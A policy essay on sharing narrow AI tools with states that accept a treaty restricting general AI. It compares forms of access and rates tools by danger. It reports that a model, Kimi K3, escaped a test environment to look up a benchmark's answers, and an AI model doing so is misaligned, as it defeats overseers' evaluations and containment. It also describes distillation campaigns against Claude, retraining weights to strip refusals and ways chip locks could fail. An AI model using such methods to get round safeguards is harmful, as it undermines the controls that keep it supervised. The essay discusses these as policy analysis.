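Narrow AI tools could be a safer incentive than chips. If a tool doesn't help with building general AI, a state that cheats or leaves the treaty can keep the tool without getting any closer to building the forbidden system. This is a good argument for offering tools as well as chips, but the proposals hardly develop it.

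### Which tools the proposals would share

Scher and colleagues' draft lets members do their own research in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but a state without researchers or data would gain little from the permission. O'Keefe's menu describes forms of help but doesn't specify the fields. Neither proposal specifies any tool, how good it must be or who must maintain it. The ozone fund, by comparison, specifies how many dollars a refrigerator factory can claim per kilogram of chemical.

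It makes sense for a treaty to be somewhat vague about which AI tools members will share, because the best tools in five years may not exist yet. But it could set a procedure, such as a right to request a tool in an agreed field and a deadline for the answer. Without such a procedure, the promise to share would resemble Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which calls for exchanging biological technology for peaceful purposes but doesn't specify how members can request it.

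Governments do not own most of the AI technology they would be promising to share. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that private companies dominate frontier development and have little commercial reason to invest in poorer markets, where they expect low profits and regulatory risk. A leading state would have to buy the tools, subsidise them or compel companies to supply them, though some companies might cooperate willingly. Scholefield and colleagues note a suggestion that sharing could attract leading states by enlarging their share of the world market, but it would then look to recipients rather like ordinary exporting.

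### What lower-income states may object to

Many recipient states have been promised such benefits before. O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in the Global South feel that schemes like the IAEA's have fallen short of their aims. Wiaterek and Snoeij give two further examples. In global health, poorer countries provide genetic resources for research but usually fail to obtain the resulting products, including those for pandemics. In space, the United Nations called for exploration to benefit all humankind, yet most poorer countries still lack the technology to benefit from it. Both are researchers who favour fairer sharing, and they do not speak for recipient governments. Their examples are brief, but developing countries have made a similar complaint about nuclear technology for decades.

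Wiaterek and Snoeij also object that "sharing" may in practice mean dependence, and that competition between the United States and China is turning it into a form of soft power, much like foreign aid. Recipients then come under pressure to choose a side when they choose a supplier. Wiaterek and Snoeij do not call this coercion, but it could become so. A government whose hospitals relied on a foreign diagnostic system would find it hard to defy the supplier, even over a matter unrelated to AI. Suppliers can help enforce a treaty by threatening to withdraw such tools, but they can use the same threat to extract other concessions.

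Some of what poorer countries want is incompatible with a restriction treaty. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, might have the leverage to demand both access to frontier AI and the means to develop it locally. MIRI's draft treaty could not allow that local development. It could only offer other kinds of control, such as votes on the treaty's rules or a say in which tools to build.

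Wiaterek and Snoeij expect few countries to be ready for the most advanced systems, because of gaps in education, infrastructure and regulation, so even a generous transfer of technology may achieve little. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines technology transfer with capacity-building, redistribution of economic gains and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety", so people who argue for poorer countries do not necessarily object to conditions. But the framework is closer to a long development programme than to a payment for signing a treaty, and it would cost suppliers far more than providing a subscription to an online model.

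### Official initiatives in 2026

The main official initiatives of late 2026 had not yet produced an agreed limit on the AI systems states may build, so there was no restraint to reward. Al Jazeera, in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), reported that Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to draw up a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Its terms were still to be negotiated. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details.

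Britain's proposal leaves the most obvious room for a technology-sharing clause. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its subjects include beneficial use, human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. A promise to share tools would fit under beneficial use, but so would a general statement that AI should benefit everyone.

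Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reported that they promised outside testing where appropriate and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits. Neither the United States nor China signed. The companies' signatures may still be a useful precedent, since a treaty that promised tools would need commitments from the firms that own them.

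Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for France's AI summit, had earlier called for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI, about five times the IAEA aid fund's recent annual target. She also backed a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. Belfield mentions no requirement that recipients limit their AI development, so these proposals were closer to ordinary development aid than to a bargain.

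## Ways of handing over a tool, and how far each can be withdrawn

Suppose a leading state has a superhuman tool for designing proteins and wants to share it with a lagging state that has accepted a restriction treaty. The leader could run the tool itself and send the laggard a vaccine design, let the laggard's scientists use the tool over the internet, ship it to them in a locked machine, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The laggard might end up with much the same vaccine in each case, but the leader could stop sending designs at any time, while it could never recall published weights.

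Clare and colleagues sort what a leader might share into three groups: the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds such as a share of AI companies' profits. These groups follow the stages of the industry, so they are more useful for working out who would benefit than what a supplier could take back. Access can mean an online service, which the supplier can switch off, or downloadable weights, which it can't recall. Resources include both rented computing power, which a provider can reduce or withdraw at will, and training methods, which can't be taken back once engineers have learned them.

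A leader can also give money instead of tools. Clare and colleagues point out that recipients may value cash more than tools of equal cost, because they can spend it on anything. That includes AI chips and engineers, so cash isn't entirely safe, but the leader can pay in instalments and stop if the recipient cheats.

The tools themselves can go out in at least six forms, listed here from the most supplier control to the least.

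| Form | What the recipient can do | Can the supplier see misuse? | Can the supplier end access? | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results | Use the answers it asked for | Sees the requests, not the later use | Yes | Past answers |
| Remote use | Ask its own questions | Often | Mostly, though intermediaries may get round a ban | Past answers, and any copy trained on them |
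| Sealed machine | Run the tool at home | Only what the machine reports | Only if the lock holds | The hardware, and the weights if someone opens it |
| Chips limited to approved work | Run and train approved models | Only what the chips report | Only if the lock holds | The chips, its own models and experienced staff |
| Downloadable weights | Run and alter the tool freely | No | No | The whole tool, without updates |
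| Training methods and skilled people | Build new tools | No | Only further help | The ability to build more |

Each column relates to the test set out earlier. A supplier that can see misuse can limit the harm members do (m). What the recipient keeps affects a defector's chance of success (s1), and the threat of losing access gives a state a reason not to defect (d1).

### Reactor fuel and the means of making it

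Nuclear suppliers make a similar distinction between a product and the means of making it. A country that buys enriched uranium for its reactors has to keep buying it, and the supplier can stop deliveries. A country with an enrichment plant can make its own, which leaves the plant's supplier little to withhold except spare parts and advice. The NPT permits such plants under inspection, but Hiroshima for Peace notes that their spread means more countries could make weapons.

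The IAEA set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan to make fuel supplies more reliable. The IAEA says it owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, which members can buy if exceptional circumstances cut off their supply and they cannot get fuel any other way. A buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no unresolved safeguards issue before the agency's Board. *Kazakhstan and IAEA Sign LEU Fuel Bank Agreement* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) says the bank was also meant to deter countries from pursuing their own enrichment technology.

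The bank took a lot of work to set up for its size. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, the Board approved it in 2010, but the last of the uranium arrived only in December 2019, after the agency had negotiated transit through Russia and China. Donors pledged $150 million to set it up and run it until 2036. Its stock can fill the core of one large reactor or refuel one three times, and the world had about 440 reactors in 2021. The bank could therefore help one or two customers but could not make up for a broad embargo.

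The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that no country had asked for any of the fuel when the plant's operator spoke to the press. The bank exists for emergencies and the commercial market has mostly worked, so the lack of requests doesn't in itself mean the bank has failed. But it also gives no evidence that the bank has led any state to forgo enrichment. The bank insures states against losing their supply, and the IAEA does not ask buyers to give up enrichment in return.

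An international body could hold a reserve copy of an AI tool in the same way, and run it for members that the leader had cut off for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The risk from theft would differ, though, because anyone who copied the weights would have the whole tool, not just a part of the reserve like a stolen cylinder of uranium.

A recipient can also return uranium. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a recipient should let the supplier reclaim what it sent, and certain items derived from it, if the IAEA can no longer inspect the recipient and the recipient refuses other checks. In May 2026 Kazakhstan signalled that it would take Iran's stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). Inspectors can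 weigh uranium as it leaves a country, but a government that deleted a model in front of them could not prove that it had kept no copy.

### Finished results

The leader keeps the most control if it runs the tool itself and sends only the results. For example, a health ministry describes a virus, the leader's scientists run the protein tool, and the ministry receives twenty candidate vaccine designs. The leader can refuse a request that looks like a search for a toxin, but once it has sent the designs, it can't see what the ministry does with them or take them back.

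The leader's leverage depends on how quickly the results lose their value. A storm forecast is worthless within days, so a state that breaks the treaty soon feels the loss, whereas a good vaccine design may be useful for decades. Forecasts, like reactor fuel, have to be resupplied, so the leader may get more continuing restraint from a forecast service than from a few medical breakthroughs that are worth more in total.

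The arrangement is also slow, because foreigners have to handle every question, and the recipient's own scientists learn little from it. It would suit a state that mainly wants vaccines much better than one that wants a say over the technology.

### Remote use and copying from answers

With remote use, the laggard's scientists query the protein tool while it runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can log and filter their requests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a series of cyber operations that used the company's Claude models, some of them by suspected state-sponsored groups, which the company identified and disrupted over six months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says its investigators ban the accounts involved. These cases show that a supplier can catch some misuse by states, but not what share of it. Misuse of a protein tool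 might be harder to catch, because a request for a molecule that binds to a human receptor could come from a drug company or a weapons laboratory.

The supplier also sees the recipient's confidential research. The supplier values this access, but the recipient's government may dislike it just as much. Remote use requires an internet connection, and Clare and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access and that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

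A more serious weakness is that the answers can help the recipient build a copy. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy but honest customer might also reach.

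The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and judges that distillation is the core of their development strategy, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who tried to extract its models' private reasoning, the record a model keeps as it solves a problem, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. American companies and agencies have an interest in blaming rivals' progress on copying, so "core" may be too strong, though the scale of the activity is harder to dismiss.

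These campaigns also weaken the claim that a supplier can end remote use whenever it likes. The three developers in Anthropic's account were working around restrictions on where customers could use Claude, and the American agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries that resell access. A state expelled from a treaty could presumably use the same market. Expulsion would still carry some penalty, because the service would be slower and less reliable.

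Each answer from an AI model gives a country a little more information it can use to imitate the model. Reactor fuel doesn't have this weakness, because a country learns nothing about how to build a centrifuge by burning it.

Suppliers can make copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the data that copiers collected by 90 to 99%. One method is to show users only a summary of the model's working. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports the company's own test: a model trained on Claude's full working scored 80.4% on a set of programming problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Part of both scores would reflect what the copying model could already do, so the drop of 8.6 points may be a large share of what it learned from Claude. Even so, the model trained on summaries was still useful.

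A protein-design tool might be harder to protect in this way because it may have no written reasoning to hide, and the customer must receive the design itself. Limits on volume would also be awkward. If 500 scientists in a national programme each submitted 20 requests on 250 working days, they would make 2.5 million permitted requests a year, nearly a sixth of the total in Anthropic's first report. The evidence so far concerns general language models, and nobody knows how many answers it would take to copy a superhuman narrow tool.

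A lagging state that copied the protein tool would have another protein tool, not a superintelligence. The copy would harm the treaty mainly by reducing the leader's leverage, since a state with a good copy no longer fears losing the original. It might also be more dangerous to third parties. Anthropic warns that developers who distil its models tend to release the results without comparable safeguards, and the original supplier cannot see how anyone uses them.

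Companies may be reluctant to defend against copying on their own, because copiers pay for what they use. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning them away. Anthropic also urged other developers to act, because copiers can move to whichever model has the weakest defences. If a treaty relied on remote use, its members would probably have to require such defences from every supplier.

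### A sealed machine in the recipient's country

A recipient that has poor internet connections, or doesn't want foreigners reading its research, could ask for the tool in a sealed machine with the model's weights locked inside. Its hospitals would design proteins on their own premises. The supplier would see only the data the machine made available, perhaps a log for visiting inspectors.

Nuclear suppliers follow the same principle with enrichment plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to supply working plants on terms that prevent the buyer from copying them, and to hold back the design and manufacturing technology as far as practicable. The buyer gets the information it needs to install the plant, run it safely and satisfy regulators. Members should also try to build the plant so that it cannot enrich uranium beyond 20%, which is well below weapons grade.

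This kind of separation exists in commercial practice. Urenco, a European company with nearly 30% of the world market for enrichment, runs centrifuge plants, but a separate firm holds the know-how for designing and making the centrifuges (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Urenco owns half of that firm, so its position differs from that of a lagging state denied the know-how. Still, the case shows that people can operate an enrichment plant without knowing how to build one. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) called the export rules agreed that year a patchwork compromise between states that wanted to stop the spread of know-how and states that feared discrimination.

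A seal on an AI model would have to be much stronger than a seal on a centrifuge. After Khan stole centrifuge designs, Pakistan still needed years to find parts and get the machines running. Someone who extracted the weights from one sealed machine would have the finished model and could easily copy it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

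### Chips that limit or report their own use

A laggard that wants to train a protein model on its own data needs computing power. The leader could rent it time on chips in the leader's data centres. Clare and colleagues suggest that providers could check the general type of work their customers run, to make sure nobody is training a high-risk model. The leader could also export AI chips, each paired with a security processor that would report what the chip had done or refuse work that the treaty didn't allow.

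Engineers have built many of the parts but not a system that rival states could trust. *International Security Applications* finds that companies already use security processors and tamper-resistant designs, mostly for commercial purposes. Manufacturers rush these products to market and did not design them to withstand a government that can spend years working on one in a laboratory. According to the report, a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but a very high degree of assurance would take longer. The casing is particularly difficult because engineers can apply formal proofs to software but have no equivalent for physical defences. Clare and colleagues also think that controls built into chips need substantial further research.

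The recipient also has reason to distrust the supplier, which might hide a flaw that let it disable the chips at will. One proposed remedy is to put two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. That might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which seems affordable. Both blocs would still have to trust the casing around the two processors, so the casing might need two layers as well.

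Inspection of the factories would help more against some kinds of cheating than others. If inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, and a state had slipped n compromised devices through production, their chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

Random checks would have a 63% chance of detecting tampering if a state had compromised 1,000 devices, but only a 0.1% chance if it had compromised one. They could therefore deter a state that wanted to train a forbidden model, which takes many chips, but would do little to deter one that wanted to steal the weights of a tool it already has, which could take a single device.

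The supplier could keep the ability to end access by making each chip depend on a licence that expires unless the supplier renews it. The licence would have to last only about a day, because 10,000 top-end chips could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in little more than that. If a state defeated the controls on what the chips could run, but not the licence, a 30-day licence would give it time for a training run about 26 times the limit. A licence that expired after a set number of operations would be safer, but it would interrupt honest users more often.

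Most chip exports have no such controls, and governments are already sharing chips on a large scale. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States keep the most powerful computing at home and among its closest allies, and supply partners with less. It cites a deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year. In theory, that many chips could reach MIRI's limit in about half an hour, so an amount of computing that seems small compared with the American total may still be far more than a restriction treaty could leave unsupervised.

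Chips left with a defector may even become more useful for a while. CNAS cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months. If that continued, a training run that takes a year today would take six or seven weeks on the same chips in two years. A treaty that banned research into more efficient training, as MIRI's draft does, would slow the trend if members obeyed it.

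### Weights, training methods and people

If a supplier shares downloadable weights, the recipient's scientists can run the protein tool offline, adapt it to local diseases and keep their work private. The supplier cannot see how they use it and can withhold only updates. Clare and colleagues consider it practically impossible to restrict or recall capabilities once they have spread widely as downloadable weights. A supplier could give the weights to one government that promises to keep them secret, but it would then depend on that government's security as well as its good faith.

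Safeguards also do much less once someone else has the weights. A supplier that runs a model remotely can screen requests before they reach it, but a copy of the weights doesn't include those filters. If the supplier has trained the model to refuse certain requests, whoever holds the weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. The same is true of stolen weights, so a supplier that offers only remote use still has to protect them.

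Training methods and skilled people are harder still to take back, because they let the recipient make tools that the leader never agreed to share. Engineers who have learned to train a protein model on large clusters of chips also know a lot about training other models. This knowledge spreads informally. DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed roughly equally well. CNAS repeats a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or perhaps just through conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

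However, people may leave the country that trained them. Clare and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Training can also help scientists emigrate, as it did in Yugoslavia's nuclear programme. A laggard may therefore gain less from a training scheme than the leader fears, and the poorest recipients, which most need the help, may lose the most graduates.

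Clare and colleagues suggest that developers could first offer controlled access to their most advanced systems, then decide whether to release them openly. The same order makes sense for a treaty. The leader could send vaccine designs in the first year, open the protein tool to remote use once it had seen what the laggard asked for, and consider a sealed machine if the hardware improved. It would learn something about the laggard at each stage while it could still stop. The laggard, however, would have to accept the narrowest help at the start, when it is giving up its own programme and has the most bargaining power to demand something better.

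## Which superhuman narrow tools would add dangerous capability

A leader that opens access in stages still has to choose which tools to share first. A tool can add danger by helping a treaty member do harm, which raises m or h in the test set out earlier, or by helping a defector build the forbidden system, which raises s1. Some tools do only one of these. A program that designed toxins could do great harm if misused but wouldn't bring anyone closer to superintelligence, while one that designed AI chips could cause the treaty to fail without hurting anyone directly.

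The history of nuclear aid suggests that how dangerous a tool is also depends on which step the recipient cannot yet manage alone, so any general ranking is rough. The ratings below are judgements, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

| Tool | Power to do harm | Help in building forbidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| Storm forecasting | Very little | None |
| Medical diagnosis | Little | None, if the tool can do nothing else |
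| Materials design | Some | A little, through better chips |
| Protein and genome design | Potentially very large | Hardly any |
| Finding software flaws | Large | Some, through stolen weights |
| Breaking ciphers | Large | Some, through stolen weights |
| Military planning | Large | Hardly any |
| Chip design | Little directly | Large |
| Automating AI research | Little directly | Very large |

### Storm forecasting

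The best-documented tool at the safe end is WeatherNext, a hurricane model. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that had previously taken forecasters about a decade.

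The model has also done well in live use. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through early September it predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately than the official American forecasts at five days. It predicted storm strength only about as well as the official forecasts, and less well than an older method that blends several models. Its predictions for Hurricane Lowell also kept changing at first, which is a drawback for officials deciding whether to evacuate an island. In October, conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that Google's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

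It is hard to do much harm with a weather-forecasting model. A navy could use it to time an operation slightly better, but the model only predicts weather from the state of the atmosphere and can't perform other tasks. A recipient might learn a little about training AI from its engineers' methods, though probably no more than from a university course.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published the model's code and weights for anyone to use, along with a smaller version that runs on a single AI chip in a free online notebook. A leading state can therefore no longer offer this model in exchange for restraint. It could offer later versions, the computing power to run 1,000 scenarios for each storm as Google now does, or the weather stations and warning sirens needed to act on a forecast and evacuate people. Those would be worth having, but much of their value would come from ordinary development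 aid rather than AI.

### Medicine and materials

A diagnostic tool does harm mainly by being wrong or by giving whoever runs it access to a country's medical records, and neither helps a state build a weapon. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system solved up to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while a group of practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI, so the comparison overstates the system's advantage, but a country with few specialists would still want such a system.

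Tools for designing materials are harder to classify. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, proposes new crystals with properties the user asks for, such as stiffness or magnetism. A stiff, light material may be equally useful in a wind turbine and a missile, and a better semiconductor might eventually improve AI chips. But someone still has to make the proposed crystal, test it and find a way to manufacture it cheaply, which limits both the good and the harm that a state without a strong industry could do with the tool.

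### Protein and genome design

The same gap between design and production exists in biology, but the potential harm could be much greater. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that existing tools could help design relatively simple things, such as toxins, but that none could design a new virus. It also stressed that anyone with a dangerous design would still need the skill and equipment to produce it.

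Part of that assessment was soon out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. These viruses cannot infect people and are far simpler than many that can. The underlying model's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The result makes a firm line between molecules and viruses harder to defend, though it doesn't show that anyone could design a human pathogen this way.

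Biological tools vary too much for a treaty to treat "protein design" as a single category. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading biological AI tools by their potential for misuse. They put 13 in the highest category, and most of these were fully open. A leader could refuse to share the riskiest quarter or so and still have many tools to offer. However, these assessments are more than a year old, and a supplier would need to assess each version of a tool separately. It would also gain little by withholding a tool that anyone could download.

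### Finding software flaws

AI systems that find software flaws have improved faster than most treaties could respond. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test of long, multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. The leading closed models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, followed within months.

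Kimi K3 was still well behind its American rivals in cyberattack ability when British and American government testers examined it in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models. NIST also reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

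A tool that finds software flaws can help a government repair its hospitals' systems, but the search is the same for a user who means to exploit the flaws. Such a tool could also weaken the treaty indirectly. A state could use it to break into a leading laboratory and steal the weights of a model it could not have trained, or to defeat the locks on its own AI chips and use them for forbidden training. China appears to share the concern. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules of October would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restrict technology that helps to find vulnerabilities.

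### Breaking ciphers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of ciphers meant to withstand future quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company obtained the results with unreleased Claude models. The most prominent result is a new quantum attack on ciphers built from "structured" lattices, whose regular patterns make the ciphers efficient. Several American standards use such lattices.

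The attack makes the work of breaking such a cipher grow more slowly as the cipher's underlying structure gets larger. If the work grew like 2^n, where n measures the structure's size, doubling n from 256 to 512 would multiply it by 2^256. If it grew like n^(log2 n), roughly the form of the new result, the same doubling would multiply it by only 2^17, or about 131,000.

That comparison leaves out the enormous amount of computation the new attack requires to begin with. A panel of cryptographers estimates in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the current standards. Older attacks need far less computation, and even they are impractical. Stronger versions of the standards add more components of a fixed size, whereas the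 new attack's advantage appears as each component grows. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

So nobody can read encrypted messages with this attack. The panel expects researchers to improve it soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards in practice. It recommends that users keep moving to the new ciphers, because quantum computers could break the old ones far more easily. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the US National Security Agency in urging users to switch quickly.

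Anthropic's handling of the results matters as much to a technology-sharing bargain as the results themselves. It showed them to several cryptographers two weeks before publishing them, but kept the models that produced them. A state with the same models might well have kept a serious attack secret, since a broken cipher is most useful to a spy while others still trust it. The models therefore belong near the dangerous end of the list, even though publishing the results made other countries somewhat safer.

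### Military planning, chip design and AI research

There is less public evidence about military planning tools, but a government's export rules suggest how dangerous it thinks they are. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that China's draft rules would ban exports of AI agents designed for national defence and critical infrastructure. A tool that plans food deliveries to flooded towns can also plan ammunition deliveries, and a state that received one could threaten its neighbours without breaking the treaty. The leader might sensibly share a narrower product, such as a missile-warning system, although even that could make its owner bolder.

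Tools for chip design and AI research matter most to a restriction treaty, because they speed up development of what it bans. A better chip lets a defector hide the same computing power in a smaller building. Better training methods reduce the computing power a defector needs, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research on them. Unlike a storm-forecasting tool, these tools also help build their own successors. In Gan's model, faster research by the follower more than halved the length of a mutual pause, and an automated researcher could plausibly add more speed than Gan assumed. China's draft would restrict exports of several chip design technologies, including some for AI processors. But the Chinese company Moonshot already advertises its open-weight model Kimi K3 for chip design and for speeding up the code that AI chips run, so this kind of help may be hard to withhold.

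### Whether training can remove the danger

A supplier might try to remove a tool's dangerous capabilities and keep the useful ones. Moonshot tried this with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing its weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during the later stages of training. It traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises, then removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

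Moonshot measured the effect by testing two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. Each version had three attempts to use each flaw to take control of the program. The version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

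The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the new model's gain over the old one. The difference between the released and unfiltered versions is even smaller for an attacker who can choose among targets. If a network had two such flaws, equally hard to exploit and independent of each other, the released version would exploit at least one 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the unfiltered version and about 56% for K3.

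Moonshot had the modest aim of not releasing weights that would push the limits of what any AI could do in hacking. It may have succeeded, since by its account K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example when they check old software that nobody has reviewed for years. A treaty would need a stricter standard than Moonshot's, because its members would care how much a tool added to what a recipient could already do, not just whether a more dangerous tool existed somewhere.

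The removal probably achieved so little because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as understanding and repairing it. In other fields, dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate from useful knowledge. A model trained on bacterial viruses but no human viruses lacks facts about human viruses that it can't easily infer from general skill. Even then, a recipient that holds the weights could supply the missing data and continue the training. Removing material from training is therefore more useful when the supplier runs the tool itself, where it adds a second barrier behind the filters on requests.

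### When the narrow tool is a general model

Google DeepMind built WeatherNext as a narrow tool, but many of the strongest tools are general models that are narrow only because their providers restrict how people use them. Microsoft's diagnostic system got its best results by organising the questions it put to one of OpenAI's general language models. Anthropic's mathematical results came from versions of Claude, which also writes software and answers letters. A leading state that offered a "medical tool" of this kind would be offering a general model with a rule that customers may ask it only about medicine.

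Such rules do have some effect. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking. An American official has alleged that Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers. If so, the article suggests, the filters might explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work, since those answers would have lacked the blocked material. But K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's test three months later, so any delay the filters caused was short.

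A general model may also act outside its field without a user asking it to. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A hurricane model cannot do anything similar because it can act only on weather data.

What matters, then, is what the recipient would have if the rule failed. Someone who got round the restrictions on WeatherNext would have more weather forecasts, whereas someone who got round the restrictions on a medical chatbot might have a programmer, a chemist and an AI researcher. The chance of failure also grows with the number of recipients. If each of 20 members had a 1% chance per year of defeating the restrictions (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so within five years would be

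1 − 0.99^(20 × 5) = 63%

A treaty could define narrowness by what a system can do when nobody restricts it, using thresholds similar to those in China's draft for AI agents. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists the draft's thresholds, and meeting any one of them makes an agent's technology subject to restriction. One covers agents that can break a task into 20 or more steps with high accuracy and success. Others include groups of at least 60 agents working together and agents that can choose reliably among 200 or more outside tools. Such thresholds would miss some dangerous tools, such as a program that designed only toxins, so the treaty would need a separate test for harm.

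The Chinese draft also shows how easily access rules can undercut such a definition. It would restrict models that have at least two trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), were trained with at least 10^26 operations, or rank among the world's ten best. But foreigners could still use these models over the internet, and technology that is already public would be exempt. According to 荣, K3 exceeds the size threshold but escapes the restriction because Moonshot has published it. The rule would protect Chinese ownership of unpublished technology better than it would limit other countries' capabilities.

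Purpose-built tools have another advantage for a restriction treaty, because a leading state could keep improving them without making general AI more capable. MIRI's draft has exceptions that would allow this for weather and protein models, whereas a medical tool based on a general model could improve only within the draft's training limit.

### Whether a safe offer is a weak one

A leader can make its offer safe without making it unattractive, because some valuable tools carry little danger. The hurricane model is one example. Google DeepMind estimates that tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people and caused $1.4 trillion in losses over the past 50 years, and an extra day's warning could prevent some of that harm at almost no risk to anyone. Diagnostic tools are similar. For a poor, storm-prone country with few doctors, these may be among the most useful tools that exist.

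However, a tool that is safe to share with a laggard is often safe to share with everyone, so its developer has less reason to hold it back. Google DeepMind published its hurricane model, whereas Anthropic kept private the models that produced its lattice results. If this is typical, the tools left to bargain with will tend to be the more dangerous ones. But companies also keep harmless products private in order to sell them, and a government could buy those for the treaty.

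In software, value and danger are strongly linked. Moonshot cut K3.1 Pro's training in hacking, and the model still scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. It would be attractive in almost any economy, but it is still very good at hacking. In AI research, value and danger can hardly be separated, because the tools are valuable for producing better AI. A country that wants rapid growth may well care more about software and general office work than about storm forecasting, so even a state with no military ambitions might find the list of safe tools disappointing.

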